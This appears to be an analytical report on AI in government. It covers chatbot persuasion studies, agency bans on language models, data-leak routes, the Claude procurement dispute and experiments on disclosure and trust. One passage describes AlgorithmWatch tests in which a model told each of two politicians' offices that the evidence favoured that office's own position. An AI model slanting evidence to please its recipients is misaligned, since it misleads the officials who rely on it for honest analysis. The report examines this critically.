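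Suppose a group opposed to the rent cap contacts 100,000 residents, and 1 per cent of them have a full conversation with its chatbot. If each of those people moves ten points and keeps 40 per cent of the change after a month, average opinion among the 100,000 will have shifted by 0.04 points, which is too little for any survey to detect. Tenants' groups would also make their own case, perhaps with their own chatbot, whereas participants in these experiments heard from one persuader at a time.

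People are also less persuaded by AI when they know more about it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two US experiments with 1,992 and 1,216 participants. A short warning reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 46 per cent.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. All of them held a view that most mainstream economists reject, and on average they moved 1.2 points towards the economists on a five-point scale. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had first told participants it was politically biased. In one version, participants saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the party they opposed.

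These results are only partly reassuring. Whoever runs a concealed operation won't warn people that they are talking to a machine. In the economics experiment, the chatbot was meant to correct what economists regard as misconceptions, so the distrust that protects people from propaganda could also make them ignore good information from a government.

Political campaigns and covert influence operations have begun using AI to hold text conversations with members of the public, according to reports that Hackenburg and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper. This shows that they are interested in the tool, but not that it works for them. An operation that few people see will have little effect on national opinion, however well its chatbot argues.

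Using language models to sway opinion could have more effect on a public consultation, where few people take part. The US consultation on AI accountability drew about 1,440 comments. If a group persuaded another 100 people to write in, their comments would make up about one in fifteen, and an official who read or summarised them all might reasonably conclude that many people shared the group's concern.

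### When the reader is an official

Chatbots can also influence officials who use them to think through a policy, even if nobody intends it. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* reports that AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of algorithms, asked his ministry for the prompts he had entered as minister. The ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role. It is hard to see how a minister could keep his thinking in that role separate from the rest of his thinking.

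There is little evidence about what officials type into chatbots. The British government released seven questions that its then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The government later refused requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

AlgorithmWatch wrote prompts of the kind it expected officials to use. In one, a policy analyst asked for replies to two politicians' offices, and each reply had to say which position on AI regulation the evidence supported. The reply to the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, said that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the reply to the office of the centre-right leader Friedrich Merz said that it favoured caution about sweeping rules. Both replies expressed "medium confidence" in their conclusions.

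AlgorithmWatch presents the difference between the model's answers as the effect of changing the politician, but the emails differed in more than the name. Esken's office said it supported strong rules, while Merz's said it worried about the burden on companies. The prompt also instructed the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The model may therefore have responded to the stated opinions. That would still be a problem, because both offices had asked for an evidence-based answer, and each would have believed that the evidence supported its position.

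Another test changed only the source of an argument. The model rated a case for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic research institute, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated it as implausible that the foundation would make this argument. Doubting the attribution is reasonable, but the task was to rate the argument's strength. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded a long-standing opponent.

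These tests were small, and AlgorithmWatch says that similar changes often made no difference. The tests don't show how often officials get slanted answers or whether those answers change their decisions. In its most dramatic example, AlgorithmWatch says the US government may have taken its April 2025 tariff formula from a chatbot, but acknowledges that this can't be proved.

The more plausible risk is that an official who regularly lets a chatbot organise a subject will gradually adopt its idea of what is relevant. Researchers cited by AlgorithmWatch call this "belief offloading". Colleagues who ask the same model similar questions may also get similar answers and mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

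Fact-checking wouldn't reveal this. AlgorithmWatch supports the advice that officials should try more than one prompt for any question. For the nuclear argument, an official could have removed the source's name and asked again.

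## Which agencies have barred language models from their computers, and why?

Between March 2023 and January 2025, at least a dozen public bodies in five countries told their staff not to use ChatGPT or similar tools at work. Many called the ban a pause while they worked out what was safe, and most have since given staff at least one approved tool. The table lists the best-documented bans, including two that cover only one company's models.

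| Public body | Start | Scope | Stated reason | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's business ministry | March 2023 | ChatGPT and several other AI tools | Sensitive information could resurface | Staff have guidance on Microsoft's Copilot Chat; the ministry has defended its block on public chatbots |
| US Patent and Trademark Office | April 2023 | Generative AI, except in an internal test environment | Security, bias and unpredictability | All trademark staff have had an in-house tool since July 2026; in May 2026 patent examiners still could not use generative AI for official examination |
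| Australia's Department of Home Affairs | May 2023 | ChatGPT, unless the department approved a business case | Lack of control over data and individual use | Approves ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for routine government information |
| US Space Force | 29 September 2023 | Web-based generative AI on government computers | "Data aggregation risks" | The Pentagon offers its staff Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok |
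| US Department of Agriculture | 16 October 2023 | All public generative AI tools | Leaks, misuse and wrong information | Still in force in autumn 2025; updated policies due by the end of 2026 |
| US Social Security Administration | By early 2024 | Generative AI, temporarily | None reported | Own chatbot since April 2025 |
| Britain's Department for Work and Pensions | By February 2024 | Public AI tools on department business or devices | None published | Lifted in May 2025, except for DeepSeek |
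| US National Archives | 6 May 2024 | ChatGPT on the agency's network and devices | Staff's text could reach other users | Staff use Google's Gemini |
| India's Finance Ministry | 29 January 2025 | All AI tools on office devices | Confidentiality | Still in force after that year's budget |
| Australian government | Early 2025 | DeepSeek on all government devices | Data security | Agencies must vet unapproved AI suppliers for foreign control |
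| US federal agencies | Early 2026 | Anthropic's Claude | Dispute over limits on its use | An appeals court upheld a related Pentagon designation in September 2026 |

Other American agencies restricted chatbots at about the same time. The General Services Administration blocked public chatbots in June 2023, and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a similar directive that summer, according to Federal News Network. FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT* also lists the Department of Energy, which allowed exceptions, and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, conditionally approved ChatGPT for its staff in late 2023.

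### Why most agencies feared a leak

*Government ministry blocks AI technology from staff use* (Cardwell, 2023) reports that New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) worried that staff would give a chatbot sensitive information that might later resurface. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) banned ChatGPT over the same concern. 404 Media's *National Archives Bans Employee Use of ChatGPT* quotes an email telling staff that ChatGPT's "unrestricted approach to reusing input data" was an unacceptable risk.

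India's Finance Ministry banned ChatGPT and DeepSeek from its computers three days before the annual budget, when its drafts are especially sensitive. People Matters' *ChatGPT, DeepSeek banned as Finance Ministry tightens AI security policies* reports that the ministry wanted to protect confidential data and kept the ban after the budget. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which makes payments to more than 20 million people, published no reason for its ban, but Trendall (2025), in *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools*, attributes it to caution about personal data.

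The US Space Force cited "data aggregation risks" when it paused the use of AI tools, according to KSL's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*. It did not explain the phrase, but aggregation is a familiar problem in military security, because facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. If 200 people each asked a chatbot to tidy up a travel request, the chatbot company's records might show where a unit was going. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that the Space Force's technology chief, Lisa Costa, also mentioned cybersecurity, data handling and procurement rules, and that the pause affected at least 500 users.

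In Australia, Mike Pezzullo, then head of Home Affairs, was more concerned about control. iTnews' *Home Affairs blocks public servants from using ChatGPT* reports that he told senators no officer should decide alone to use the tool because it would "make [their] day go faster". Staff could apply for an exception, but Pezzullo doubted that answering senators' letters faster would justify one. This comes close to a ban on using the tool to draft official correspondence, though he objected to the lack of safeguards, not the quality of the letters.

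Agencies may have concentrated on leaks because they cannot take back leaked text, whereas staff can correct a bad draft before publishing it if they notice the errors. NARA's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warned staff about false or misleading answers as well as about data. When the agency blocked ChatGPT just over six months later, its reported reasons were all about data.

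### Two bans that concern the output

Jamie Holcombe, the technology chief of the US Patent and Trademark Office, barred generative AI in an April 2023 memo because of its "bias, unpredictability, and malicious behavior", according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Patent Office Won’t Let Its Employees Use AI Tools*. PYMNTS's *US Patent Office Bans In-House GenAI Use* reports that he also cited security. Unpredictability is a serious problem for an office that has to treat similar applications alike, because two examiners could ask a model the same question and get different answers.

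In a March 2023 risk assessment, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2023) rated ChatGPT's risk as "HIGH", citing phishing, malware, leaks and misleading answers. That October, its chief information officer, Gary Washington (2023), prohibited staff from using public generative AI tools in *Interim Guidance on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence at USDA*. A separate clause prohibited them from using generative AI to translate or interpret for applicants to USDA programmes or participants in them. Washington's reason was an "unacceptable risk of providing erroneous information".

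Of all these bans, this clause comes closest to addressing the problem in Virginia. It applies to secure tools as well as public ones, which makes sense because a bad translation can make a farmer miss a loan deadline even if the software runs on a government server. Staff who want an exception have to ask a review board.

The clause has a gap, though, because Washington exempted "traditional" AI, defined as AI that performs a specific task in response to specific inputs. A dedicated translation system arguably fits that definition, and Google Translate was one when it produced the Virginia notice. Staff who were unsure how to classify a tool could ask the board, but someone who had used Google Translate for years might not think to ask.

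The clause was still in force around autumn 2025, when USDA scientist Kellyn Babbitt listed it in *Artificial Intelligence at USDA and PPQ*, a presentation on the department's rules. By then, the Justice Department had asked all agencies to consider machine translation for people with limited English. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since an agency can consider machine translation and reject it, but they show that the two departments judged the same risk differently.

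Bans that follow a faulty document are rarer still, although the Victorian regulator ordered one after the court report about the doll.

### How typed text can end up in someone else's answer

Suppose an official pastes an unannounced housing rule into a free chatbot and asks for a plainer version. The text could then travel through five steps:

1. The browser sends the whole draft to the company's computers, because the model runs there and not on the official's laptop. Encryption protects the draft on the way, but the company's software has to decrypt it to produce an answer.
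2. The company usually stores the draft and the answer, so that the user can come back to the conversation.
3. The stored copy can leak in ordinary ways. A hacker may break in, or a fault may show it to another customer. Hogg (2024), in *Britain’s Social Security has banned its staff from using ChatGPT*, reports that Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT had exposed users' messages and payment information.
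4. If its terms and the user's settings allow, the company may add the conversation to the training text for a later model. Training then adjusts the model's numbers to make wording like the draft's more probable.
5. Someone who asks the later model about housing rules could receive a passage from the draft.

The last step is much less likely than the first. Models tend to reproduce text that appears many times in their training material, so a single draft may never resurface. If it does, the company will have trouble removing it, because it can delete a stored conversation but can't easily find and undo the effect of one document on the model's billions of numbers. Keith Day, NARA's head of information security, had this in mind when he warned staff, in a memo quoted by Federal News Network, that their data would become part of a "living data set".

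NARA overstated the danger in 2023 when it told staff that what they typed into a chatbot "will be incorporated into other responses". One user's draft could appear in another user's response only if the company trained a model on the draft and the model then reproduced it.

But the agencies' case doesn't depend on the last two steps. The Department of the Interior (2026) defines a data leak as sharing or processing data outside an approved "trust boundary". Under USDA's rules, giving non-public information to a public tool is itself a prohibited release. By either standard, the official has leaked the housing rule by pressing Enter, even if nobody looks at it. Turning off training in the chatbot's settings would prevent steps 4 and 5 but not the first three.

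#### What a contract or a private server changes

An enterprise contract typically stops the provider from training on an agency's text and limits who can see it. The text still goes to the provider's computers, so the agency relies on the provider to keep its promises and on its own staff to choose the right settings. In 2024, Day told NARA staff that Copilot and Gemini, unlike ChatGPT, kept agencies' data in a private repository. But the protection depends more on the version an agency buys than on the brand. The US Senate's administrators, for example, have approved ChatGPT Enterprise for Senate data, according to a memo published by 404 Media.

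An agency can also run a commercial model in a closed environment. New Zealand's Social Investment Agency (2026) uses OpenAI's models on a certified platform with no internet connection, where staff can analyse internal documents and draft reports.

The US Social Security Administration's private chatbot runs on an OpenAI model that does not learn from what staff type, but administrators can see everything, according to Government Executive's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025). A similar record of what staff typed would have helped the Victorian child protection department investigate its court report.

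With local hosting, the agency downloads an openly available model and runs it on its own computers. The provider never receives the text, so none of the five steps can happen, but the agency has to maintain the machines and guard against leaks by its own people.

None of these arrangements makes the output more accurate.

### From blocking to approved tools

NARA changed course fastest. It blocked ChatGPT in May 2024 and was promoting Gemini to its staff the following month, as 404 Media learned from a presentation. Some employees were worried about using AI in archiving. NARA's current list of AI uses describes Gemini as fully deployed in email and documents, where it helps staff summarise and draft. *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Shakir, 2025) bars staff from entering sensitive data and requires a person to review all output.

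The Social Security Administration launched its chatbot in April 2025 without first testing it on questions about Social Security. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could give outdated answers about any benefit rule that had changed since. The new chatbot addressed the risk of leaks, but the agency told staff to check its responses, which left each employee responsible for catching wrong answers. Jack Smalligan, a policy researcher and former federal budget official, told Government Executive that planned staff cuts might push the agency into using AI tools before it had tested them properly.

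The DWP's ban on public chatbots overlapped with a trial of a paid one, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which 3,549 office staff used from October 2024 to March 2025. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day, and 73 per cent of participants said their work was better. Both figures come from users' answers rather than checks of their writing. The department lifted its ban in May 2025, though staff still need approval to use AI with personal or sensitive data.

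Australia's attitude changed the most. Its Digital Transformation Agency's *Tools* promises guidance that will give public servants the confidence to use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with information marked OFFICIAL, the label for routine government business. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons' *Not sensitive?*, this replaced more cautious advice, but the permission doesn't cover information marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or higher. Each agency still has to decide whether to allow access.

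Australian agencies have also bought AI tools on a large scale, with about 29,000 paid Copilot licences across 67 federal bodies, according to iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites*. The government is also running early tests of its own assistant, which includes models such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Department of Finance's *GovAI Chat alpha trial now open*.

In the United States, discounted government-wide contracts have made the change cheaper. FedScoop reports that the federal personnel office used them to give staff ChatGPT and Copilot. In September 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to a service that had started with Gemini. More than 1.7 million people had signed up by then, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Dept opens use of three major AI tools for employees* (2026). The Pentagon suggests using ChatGPT to read documents in unclassified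 administrative and policy work.

The Patent Office has moved more slowly where legal decisions are involved. USPTO's *Head of the class* announces that all trademark staff, including the lawyers who examine applications, gained access to an in-house language model on 1 July 2026. Patent examiners were still waiting in May. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026) reports that the office will start with small pilots and expand them only if there is clear evidence that they improve the work. Every suggestion must be traceable to a source, and the examiner remains the author. These conditions address the 2023 memo's concern about unpredictability, which a data contract could not have addressed.

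USDA is the slowest of the group. By October 2025 its review board had cleared over two dozen proposals, but only for exploration, according to the *USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Alvares, 2025). Alvares expected a new regulation that autumn. The department then missed the White House's December deadline for a generative AI policy, according to *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (USDA Office of Inspector General, 2026). USDA now expects to finish updating its policies by 31 December 2026.

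New Zealand's MBIE has given staff guidance on Copilot Chat but still blocks public tools it considers "ungoverned". Its chief data officer, Puawai Wereta, defended the block in a statement to the NZ Herald, citing the ministry's duty to protect information that people give it.

### Bans based on who controls the model

When the DWP allowed ChatGPT in May 2025, it told staff not to access DeepSeek. According to Trendall, the DWP appears to have been the first British department to name the Chinese company in a ban. Other governments had acted within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model that January. Taiwan's digital ministry told agencies not to use it on 31 January, and the governor of Texas barred it from state devices the same day. The US Navy had already warned its personnel not to use it. Australia and South Korea also restricted it on government devices, citing data security.

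An agency that distrusts OpenAI can negotiate a contract and sue if the company breaks it. A contract is less reassuring with DeepSeek, because governments also worry that the Chinese state could require the company to hand over data regardless of the terms.

This argument applies to DeepSeek's own app and website. The company also publishes its models, so an agency could run one on its own computers without sending any text to China. Local hosting would solve the data problem but not the problem of answers that follow the Chinese government's positions. An order against DeepSeek therefore needs to specify whether it covers the service, the models or both.

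Australia now has a more general test. According to iTnews, agencies may use AI products with OFFICIAL information if the supplier has passed an assessment of foreign ownership, control or influence. They may also use other suppliers if they make additional checks themselves. India's Finance Ministry, by contrast, barred both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. From Delhi's point of view, both send government text to a foreign company.

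#### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that relying on a supplier endangers security. The State Department switched to ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*.

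Courts have reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's two versions of the designation, which were made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

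The government's concern has some merit, because a military that builds a model into its work is vulnerable if the supplier can change how the model behaves or object to a particular use. But other companies that update their own models have a similar ability, and the Pentagon offers its staff products from three of them. The government could reply that the ability matters more when a company has already named uses it won't support, but that would count the company's stated position against it, which is close to what the California court called retaliation. A government is normally free to reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but it is harder to say whether it may also label that supplier a security risk.

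Neither ruling depended on how well Claude writes or translates. The order still matters for official texts, because an office that tested one model on its own notices can't assume the replacement will handle them equally well. Australia, a close American ally, lists Claude among the tools its public servants may use.

### Do the bans work?

An agency can block a website on its own computers but not on an employee's phone, so some orders try to cover both. USDA prohibits staff from using public AI tools for official work on any equipment, and the DWP's 2024 ban applied to all department business. India's order appears narrower. Lokmat Times' *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Usage on Official Devices* (2025) reports that employees may still use AI on personal devices. If they may use it for work, an official could upload a photo of a confidential letter from a phone, and the ministry would have no record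 of it.

Even the block on office computers may be incomplete. In 2023, officials in Washington warned USDA staff that some sites might get through because new ones kept appearing, and told technology managers to look for unauthorised use.

There is little direct evidence of how many people ignore a ban. The best comes from the survey of British public services, which found that some doctors used machine translation despite the health service's guidelines. But those guidelines are advice, and a technical block would presumably stop more people.

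Asking staff about their use of a tool after banning it is unlikely to produce a reliable figure. Home Affairs sent out a questionnaire after it blocked ChatGPT, then described about seven months of earlier use as "general curiosity", according to iTnews' *Home Affairs downplays staff code experiments with ChatGPT*. That may be accurate, but employees have a reason to play down something their employer has just banned. Most may not even reply, as the Victorian department found when it emailed its staff.

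USDA's inspector general calls unsanctioned AI use "shadow AI" and warns that it could expose sensitive data, but doesn't estimate how common it is. The inspectors found that 73 of the department's 82 listed AI systems had started operating without the required security authorisation. This suggests that blocking a few well-known websites is easier than checking the AI an agency already runs. It isn't evidence that staff broke the ban, because the department knew about these systems and many may have nothing to do with chatbots.

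The ban also had drawbacks. Babbitt, who works on plant health, told colleagues that USDA had blocked major AI companies' technical documentation as well as their chatbots. Staff had no approved language model apart from a Copilot test, so they relied heavily on outside researchers and vendors, who tried out generative AI on their own secure networks. The experiments still went ahead, but on computers over which USDA has less control than it has over its own.

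An approved tool removes one reason to break the rules, which is why Canada built GCtranslate for staff who were already using free websites. An agency could test whether this works by comparing visits to public chatbots before and after it introduces its own. Network logs would miss visits on people's phones, but a steep fall in visits from office computers, together with heavy use of the new tool, would suggest that staff had switched. A small fall would suggest that the tool doesn't do what they need.

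## Do people trust official text less when a machine had a hand in it?

Many agencies that once barred language models now give their staff an approved tool, so more of what they publish will be written with a machine's help. How readers react will depend on what they find out. They may learn that a notice contained an error, or only that a machine helped write a good one. They may also hear about so many fakes that they begin to doubt genuine messages. Better checking would reduce errors, but it won't reassure people who dislike getting machine-written letters or who suspect that a message is forged.

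Most of the experiments are about disclosure, probably because a label is easy to add to a text and then take away.

### Replies from legislators

In 2023, Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University published an early experiment on US legislators' replies to their constituents. According to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023), each participant saw four replies. A language model had helped to write three of them, with different amounts of human involvement, and the fourth was either an ordinary human reply or a form letter. Participants then rated whether "the legislator can be trusted". Some of them knew which replies AI had drafted.

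The form letter did badly, and the AI-assisted replies did much better, particularly those with human involvement. The effect on trust depends on what the AI reply replaces, so the GovLab's conclusion that AI increases constituents' trust is too general.

*Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) has a similar design. Volunteers played legislative staff and answered letters, some with help from GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Another 1,000 people then rated how "helpful and reasonable" the replies were, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the raters saw a label on any reply that involved AI.

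| Reply | No label | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Model's draft, edited by a person | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Model alone | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Person alone | 0.57 | – |
| Real legislators' automatic reply | 0.24 | – |

The drop for edited drafts could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The paper gives nearly the same p-value for the model's unedited replies, but the reported test statistic corresponds to a value below 0.01, so that drop is probably real. Both measured drops from labelling were a few hundredths of a point, while the gap between a labelled machine reply and the automatic one was 0.32. However, the human writers were not experienced caseworkers. A reader can also find a reply helpful without trusting the person who sent it.

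### What a label costs

The most relevant test of an agency's own messages is *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all the posts, but some participants saw a label saying that AI had generated or edited them.

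AI labels on the CDC's posts lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points, from about 6.2 on a seven-point scale. Posts labeled "edited by AI" were no more credible to readers than those labeled "generated by AI". Trust in the CDC itself fell by only 0.01 points.

Participants who saw a label also learned slightly less. Their odds of answering a question correctly were 17 per cent lower, which, at the average score of 6.3 out of 8, is a drop of about a quarter of a question. Long and colleagues describe this as a loss of 17 per cent of the content, but that is the fall in the odds, not in the share of correct answers.

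A larger British experiment also found that an AI label had a small negative effect. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 people whom a polling company had recruited from randomly chosen addresses. Everyone read an article about giving all citizens a basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated the article. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for it.

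AI labels didn't make policy messages less persuasive in the United States either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. The messages moved opinion by almost ten percentage points on average, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the label.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found much larger effects. In all 13 of its experiments, people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who did not. According to a press release from the researchers' university, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students' trust fell by 16 per cent when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 per cent.

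Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to legitimacy, meaning that people regard AI as an improper way to do the job. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) supports this explanation, which may also account for the smaller loss of trust in the CDC. A client who pays a designer for personal skill may feel cheated by the use of AI, but few people expect a health agency's post to be anyone's personal work. People can also judge the CDC by its long record, so one label adds relatively little to what they know. None of the examples in the press release involves a government, and their percentages probably overstate how much trust a tax office would lose by labelling a letter.

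#### Can better wording help?

Ober reports that trust fell even when the disclosure said that a human had reviewed the AI's output or that AI had only proofread the text. However, Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which the effect disappeared once readers had a definition of limited AI involvement.

In the British experiment, half the participants first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. The results imply that the label lowered scores by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to make this drop larger. They suggest it made AI seem more normal. If so, the drop may shrink as people get used to the technology.

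More detailed disclosure can also lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered readers' stated trust, but both led more people to check the sources. The study had 40 participants, so it is weak evidence about how to word a disclosure. For an official text, more source-checking would be good if it means that readers open the authentic version.

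An agency that wants to label a translation has even less evidence to guide it. In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and Holger de Vreese (2026) note that earlier research on news offers little evidence on how disclosures for different tasks compare. Readers may well object less to a machine translating a rule than to a machine writing it, but none of these experiments tested that.

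### Does it pay to keep quiet?

If an AI label makes a message less credible, an agency has a reason to leave it off, but it then risks a worse reaction if someone finds out. To test this, Long and colleagues showed one group the posts without a label, then told them that, according to news reports, the CDC used AI for such posts and had decided not to disclose it. That group's trust in the agency was 0.51 points lower than that of people who were never told of any AI use. Schilke and Reimann also found that exposure by a third party reduced trust more than disclosure did.

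Suppose an agency cares equally about a point of credibility for a post and a point of trust in the agency itself. Labelling the post loses 0.18 points for certain, while leaving it unlabelled loses 0.51 points only if people find out that a machine was involved. The expected loss is therefore smaller without a label when the chance of exposure is below about 35 per cent, as it probably is for a single post.

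An agency that uses a model every week faces a greater risk of exposure. If it publishes 100 unlabelled posts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 63 per cent. The expected loss of trust is then about 0.32 points, which is more than the loss caused by a label. Exposure would also reduce trust in messages written without a model, because people would trust the agency itself less.

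These figures come from one experiment, and the 0.51 may not apply to milder cases. Participants read that the CDC had deliberately concealed its use of AI, and people might more easily forgive an agency that had never thought about labels. The researchers also measured trust within minutes, so the loss could fade, or grow if the story stayed in the news.

Ordinary readers are unlikely to notice when an agency publishes machine-written text without disclosing it. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people recognised machine-written text 50 to 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. But journalists and academics have caught invented references in government reports, and software can search thousands of documents for patterns.

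Suvanto and colleagues looked for AI use in written statements to the British Parliament and motions by members of the Swedish parliament. They trained a classifier on texts from before 2021 and on machine-written versions of the same texts, then ran it on newer ones. They found a steady rise in undisclosed AI use in both parliaments from 2022 onwards.

This shows that undisclosed use is common, but not that politicians are hiding anything. The guidelines on disclosure are vague and mostly voluntary, and an author may not think that a paragraph tidied up by a model needs a label. Some of the rise could come from people who have picked up chatbots' phrasing and use it in their own writing. Still, anyone can now run such a test on an agency's archive, including texts published years ago, so undisclosed use can still be exposed after a notice goes out of date.

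### Do people start to doubt genuine messages?

In the British experiment, the label did not make readers suspicious of everything else they read. People who saw it were no more worried about online misinformation than people who did not, with a difference of 0.01 points on a five-point scale.

In the CDC experiment, some participants saw a statement that the agency had not used AI. This raised credibility only slightly compared with saying nothing, and the difference could be due to chance. If people already suspected that any post might be machine-made, the statement should have reassured them. Long and colleagues infer that participants weren't suspicious unless something prompted them to be.

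Both experiments date from 2024 and involved a few minutes of reading, so they can't show how a year of hearing about cloned officials and forged notices affects trust. Warnings about fakes may reduce trust more than AI labels do, because research that Wang and colleagues cite found that marking one text as misinformation can lower trust in unrelated texts. An agency that warns people about forged tax letters could therefore make them doubt its real ones, unless it also tells them how to check.

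### What happens after a real mistake?

None of these studies links a real machine error in an official text to a measured change in trust. The accounts of actual errors describe apologies, a partial refund and a withdrawn policy, but they don't include surveys of public opinion before and after. It is plausible that such errors damage trust in government, but so far that claim rests on judgement.

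In a second experiment, Kreps and Jakesch came close to testing how people react to misleading AI text. They compared relevant AI replies with poor, irrelevant ones. But readers can easily spot an irrelevant reply, whereas they may follow a fluent mistranslation and later be fined, which gives them more reason to be angry.

People may also judge a machine's mistake more harshly than a person's. Psychologists call the tendency to trust software less than people "algorithm aversion", and Wang and colleagues note that it tends to appear when the software's earlier errors are prominent. If this applies to official texts, an agency would lose more trust over a machine's mistranslation than over the same mistake by a human translator.

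An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Everyone would read the same notice. One group would then be told that a human translator had made an error in it, another that a machine had, and a third nothing about an error. The comparison between the two error groups matters most, because any error probably lowers trust, whoever or whatever made it. If answers varied as much as they did for the CDC, the experiment would need about 800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points, or about 130 per group for a difference of 0.5 points.

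Researchers could also vary who really wrote a text separately from who readers think wrote it. *When GenAI writes public foresight reports* (2025) studied both with 307 participants, using government reports about the future, but it looked at how convincing the reports were and whether people wanted to read them. Applying the same approach to trust would show whether readers trust a text less because it contains an error or because they think a machine wrote it.

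### What surveys can predict

People are wary of government AI when asked about it in general. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked people how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six good outcomes with AI. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 35 per cent were confident of none of them. More people expected better-tailored services (43 per cent) than openness about how government uses AI (34 per cent).

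Opposition can be stronger when the question is more direct. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), an experiment about tax, welfare and bail decisions, 49 per cent of answers favoured less AI in government and 19 per cent favoured more. Telling people about efficiency gains raised their trust, while stressing the risks lowered both their trust and their sense of control.

The OECD warns against treating such answers as informed, stable attitudes. Only 40 per cent of people felt they understood AI well enough to explain it. People who trusted their government also tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, so some of the answers reflect views of the government rather than of AI. Similarly, in a Belgian experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), general information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust. Their existing views on privacy,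 government and AI predicted it better.

Surveys help identify who will need convincing. In the OECD results, the share with no positive expectations rose from 24 per cent of people under 30 to 41 per cent of those aged 50 and over. But surveys are much less useful for predicting how someone will react to a particular letter. In the 2023 study of legislators' replies, people who had just used the tool to draft whole messages were keen to use it for their own email, but less comfortable with their legislators using it. The people who then read the replies, however, rated those drafts above the ones that humans had written alone, even with a label.

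### When machine-made text raises trust

Language models might also increase trust, if they make official texts clearer or more polite. Zhang and Nie (2025), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, had GPT-4o rewrite real replies from Chinese officials to members of the public. They asked 220 people in mainland China to rate both originals and rewritten versions. They don't mention telling participants which were which.

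The rewritten replies raised trust in government by about 0.27 points on a five-point scale. Politeness improved by 0.34 points and clarity by only 0.10, so tone probably mattered more than plain wording. The participants were mostly young, urban graduates, and they were asked how far each reply contributed to their trust in government, not whether they trusted it more a month later.

A more serious problem is that Zhang and Nie measured how the replies came across, not whether they were still accurate. They had the model offer reassurance where appropriate, by outlining the steps under way or setting clear expectations. Suppose an official writes that the council has received a complaint about a broken street light. If the model turns this into a promise that engineers will inspect the light this week, the resident will trust the council more until the week passes without an inspection.

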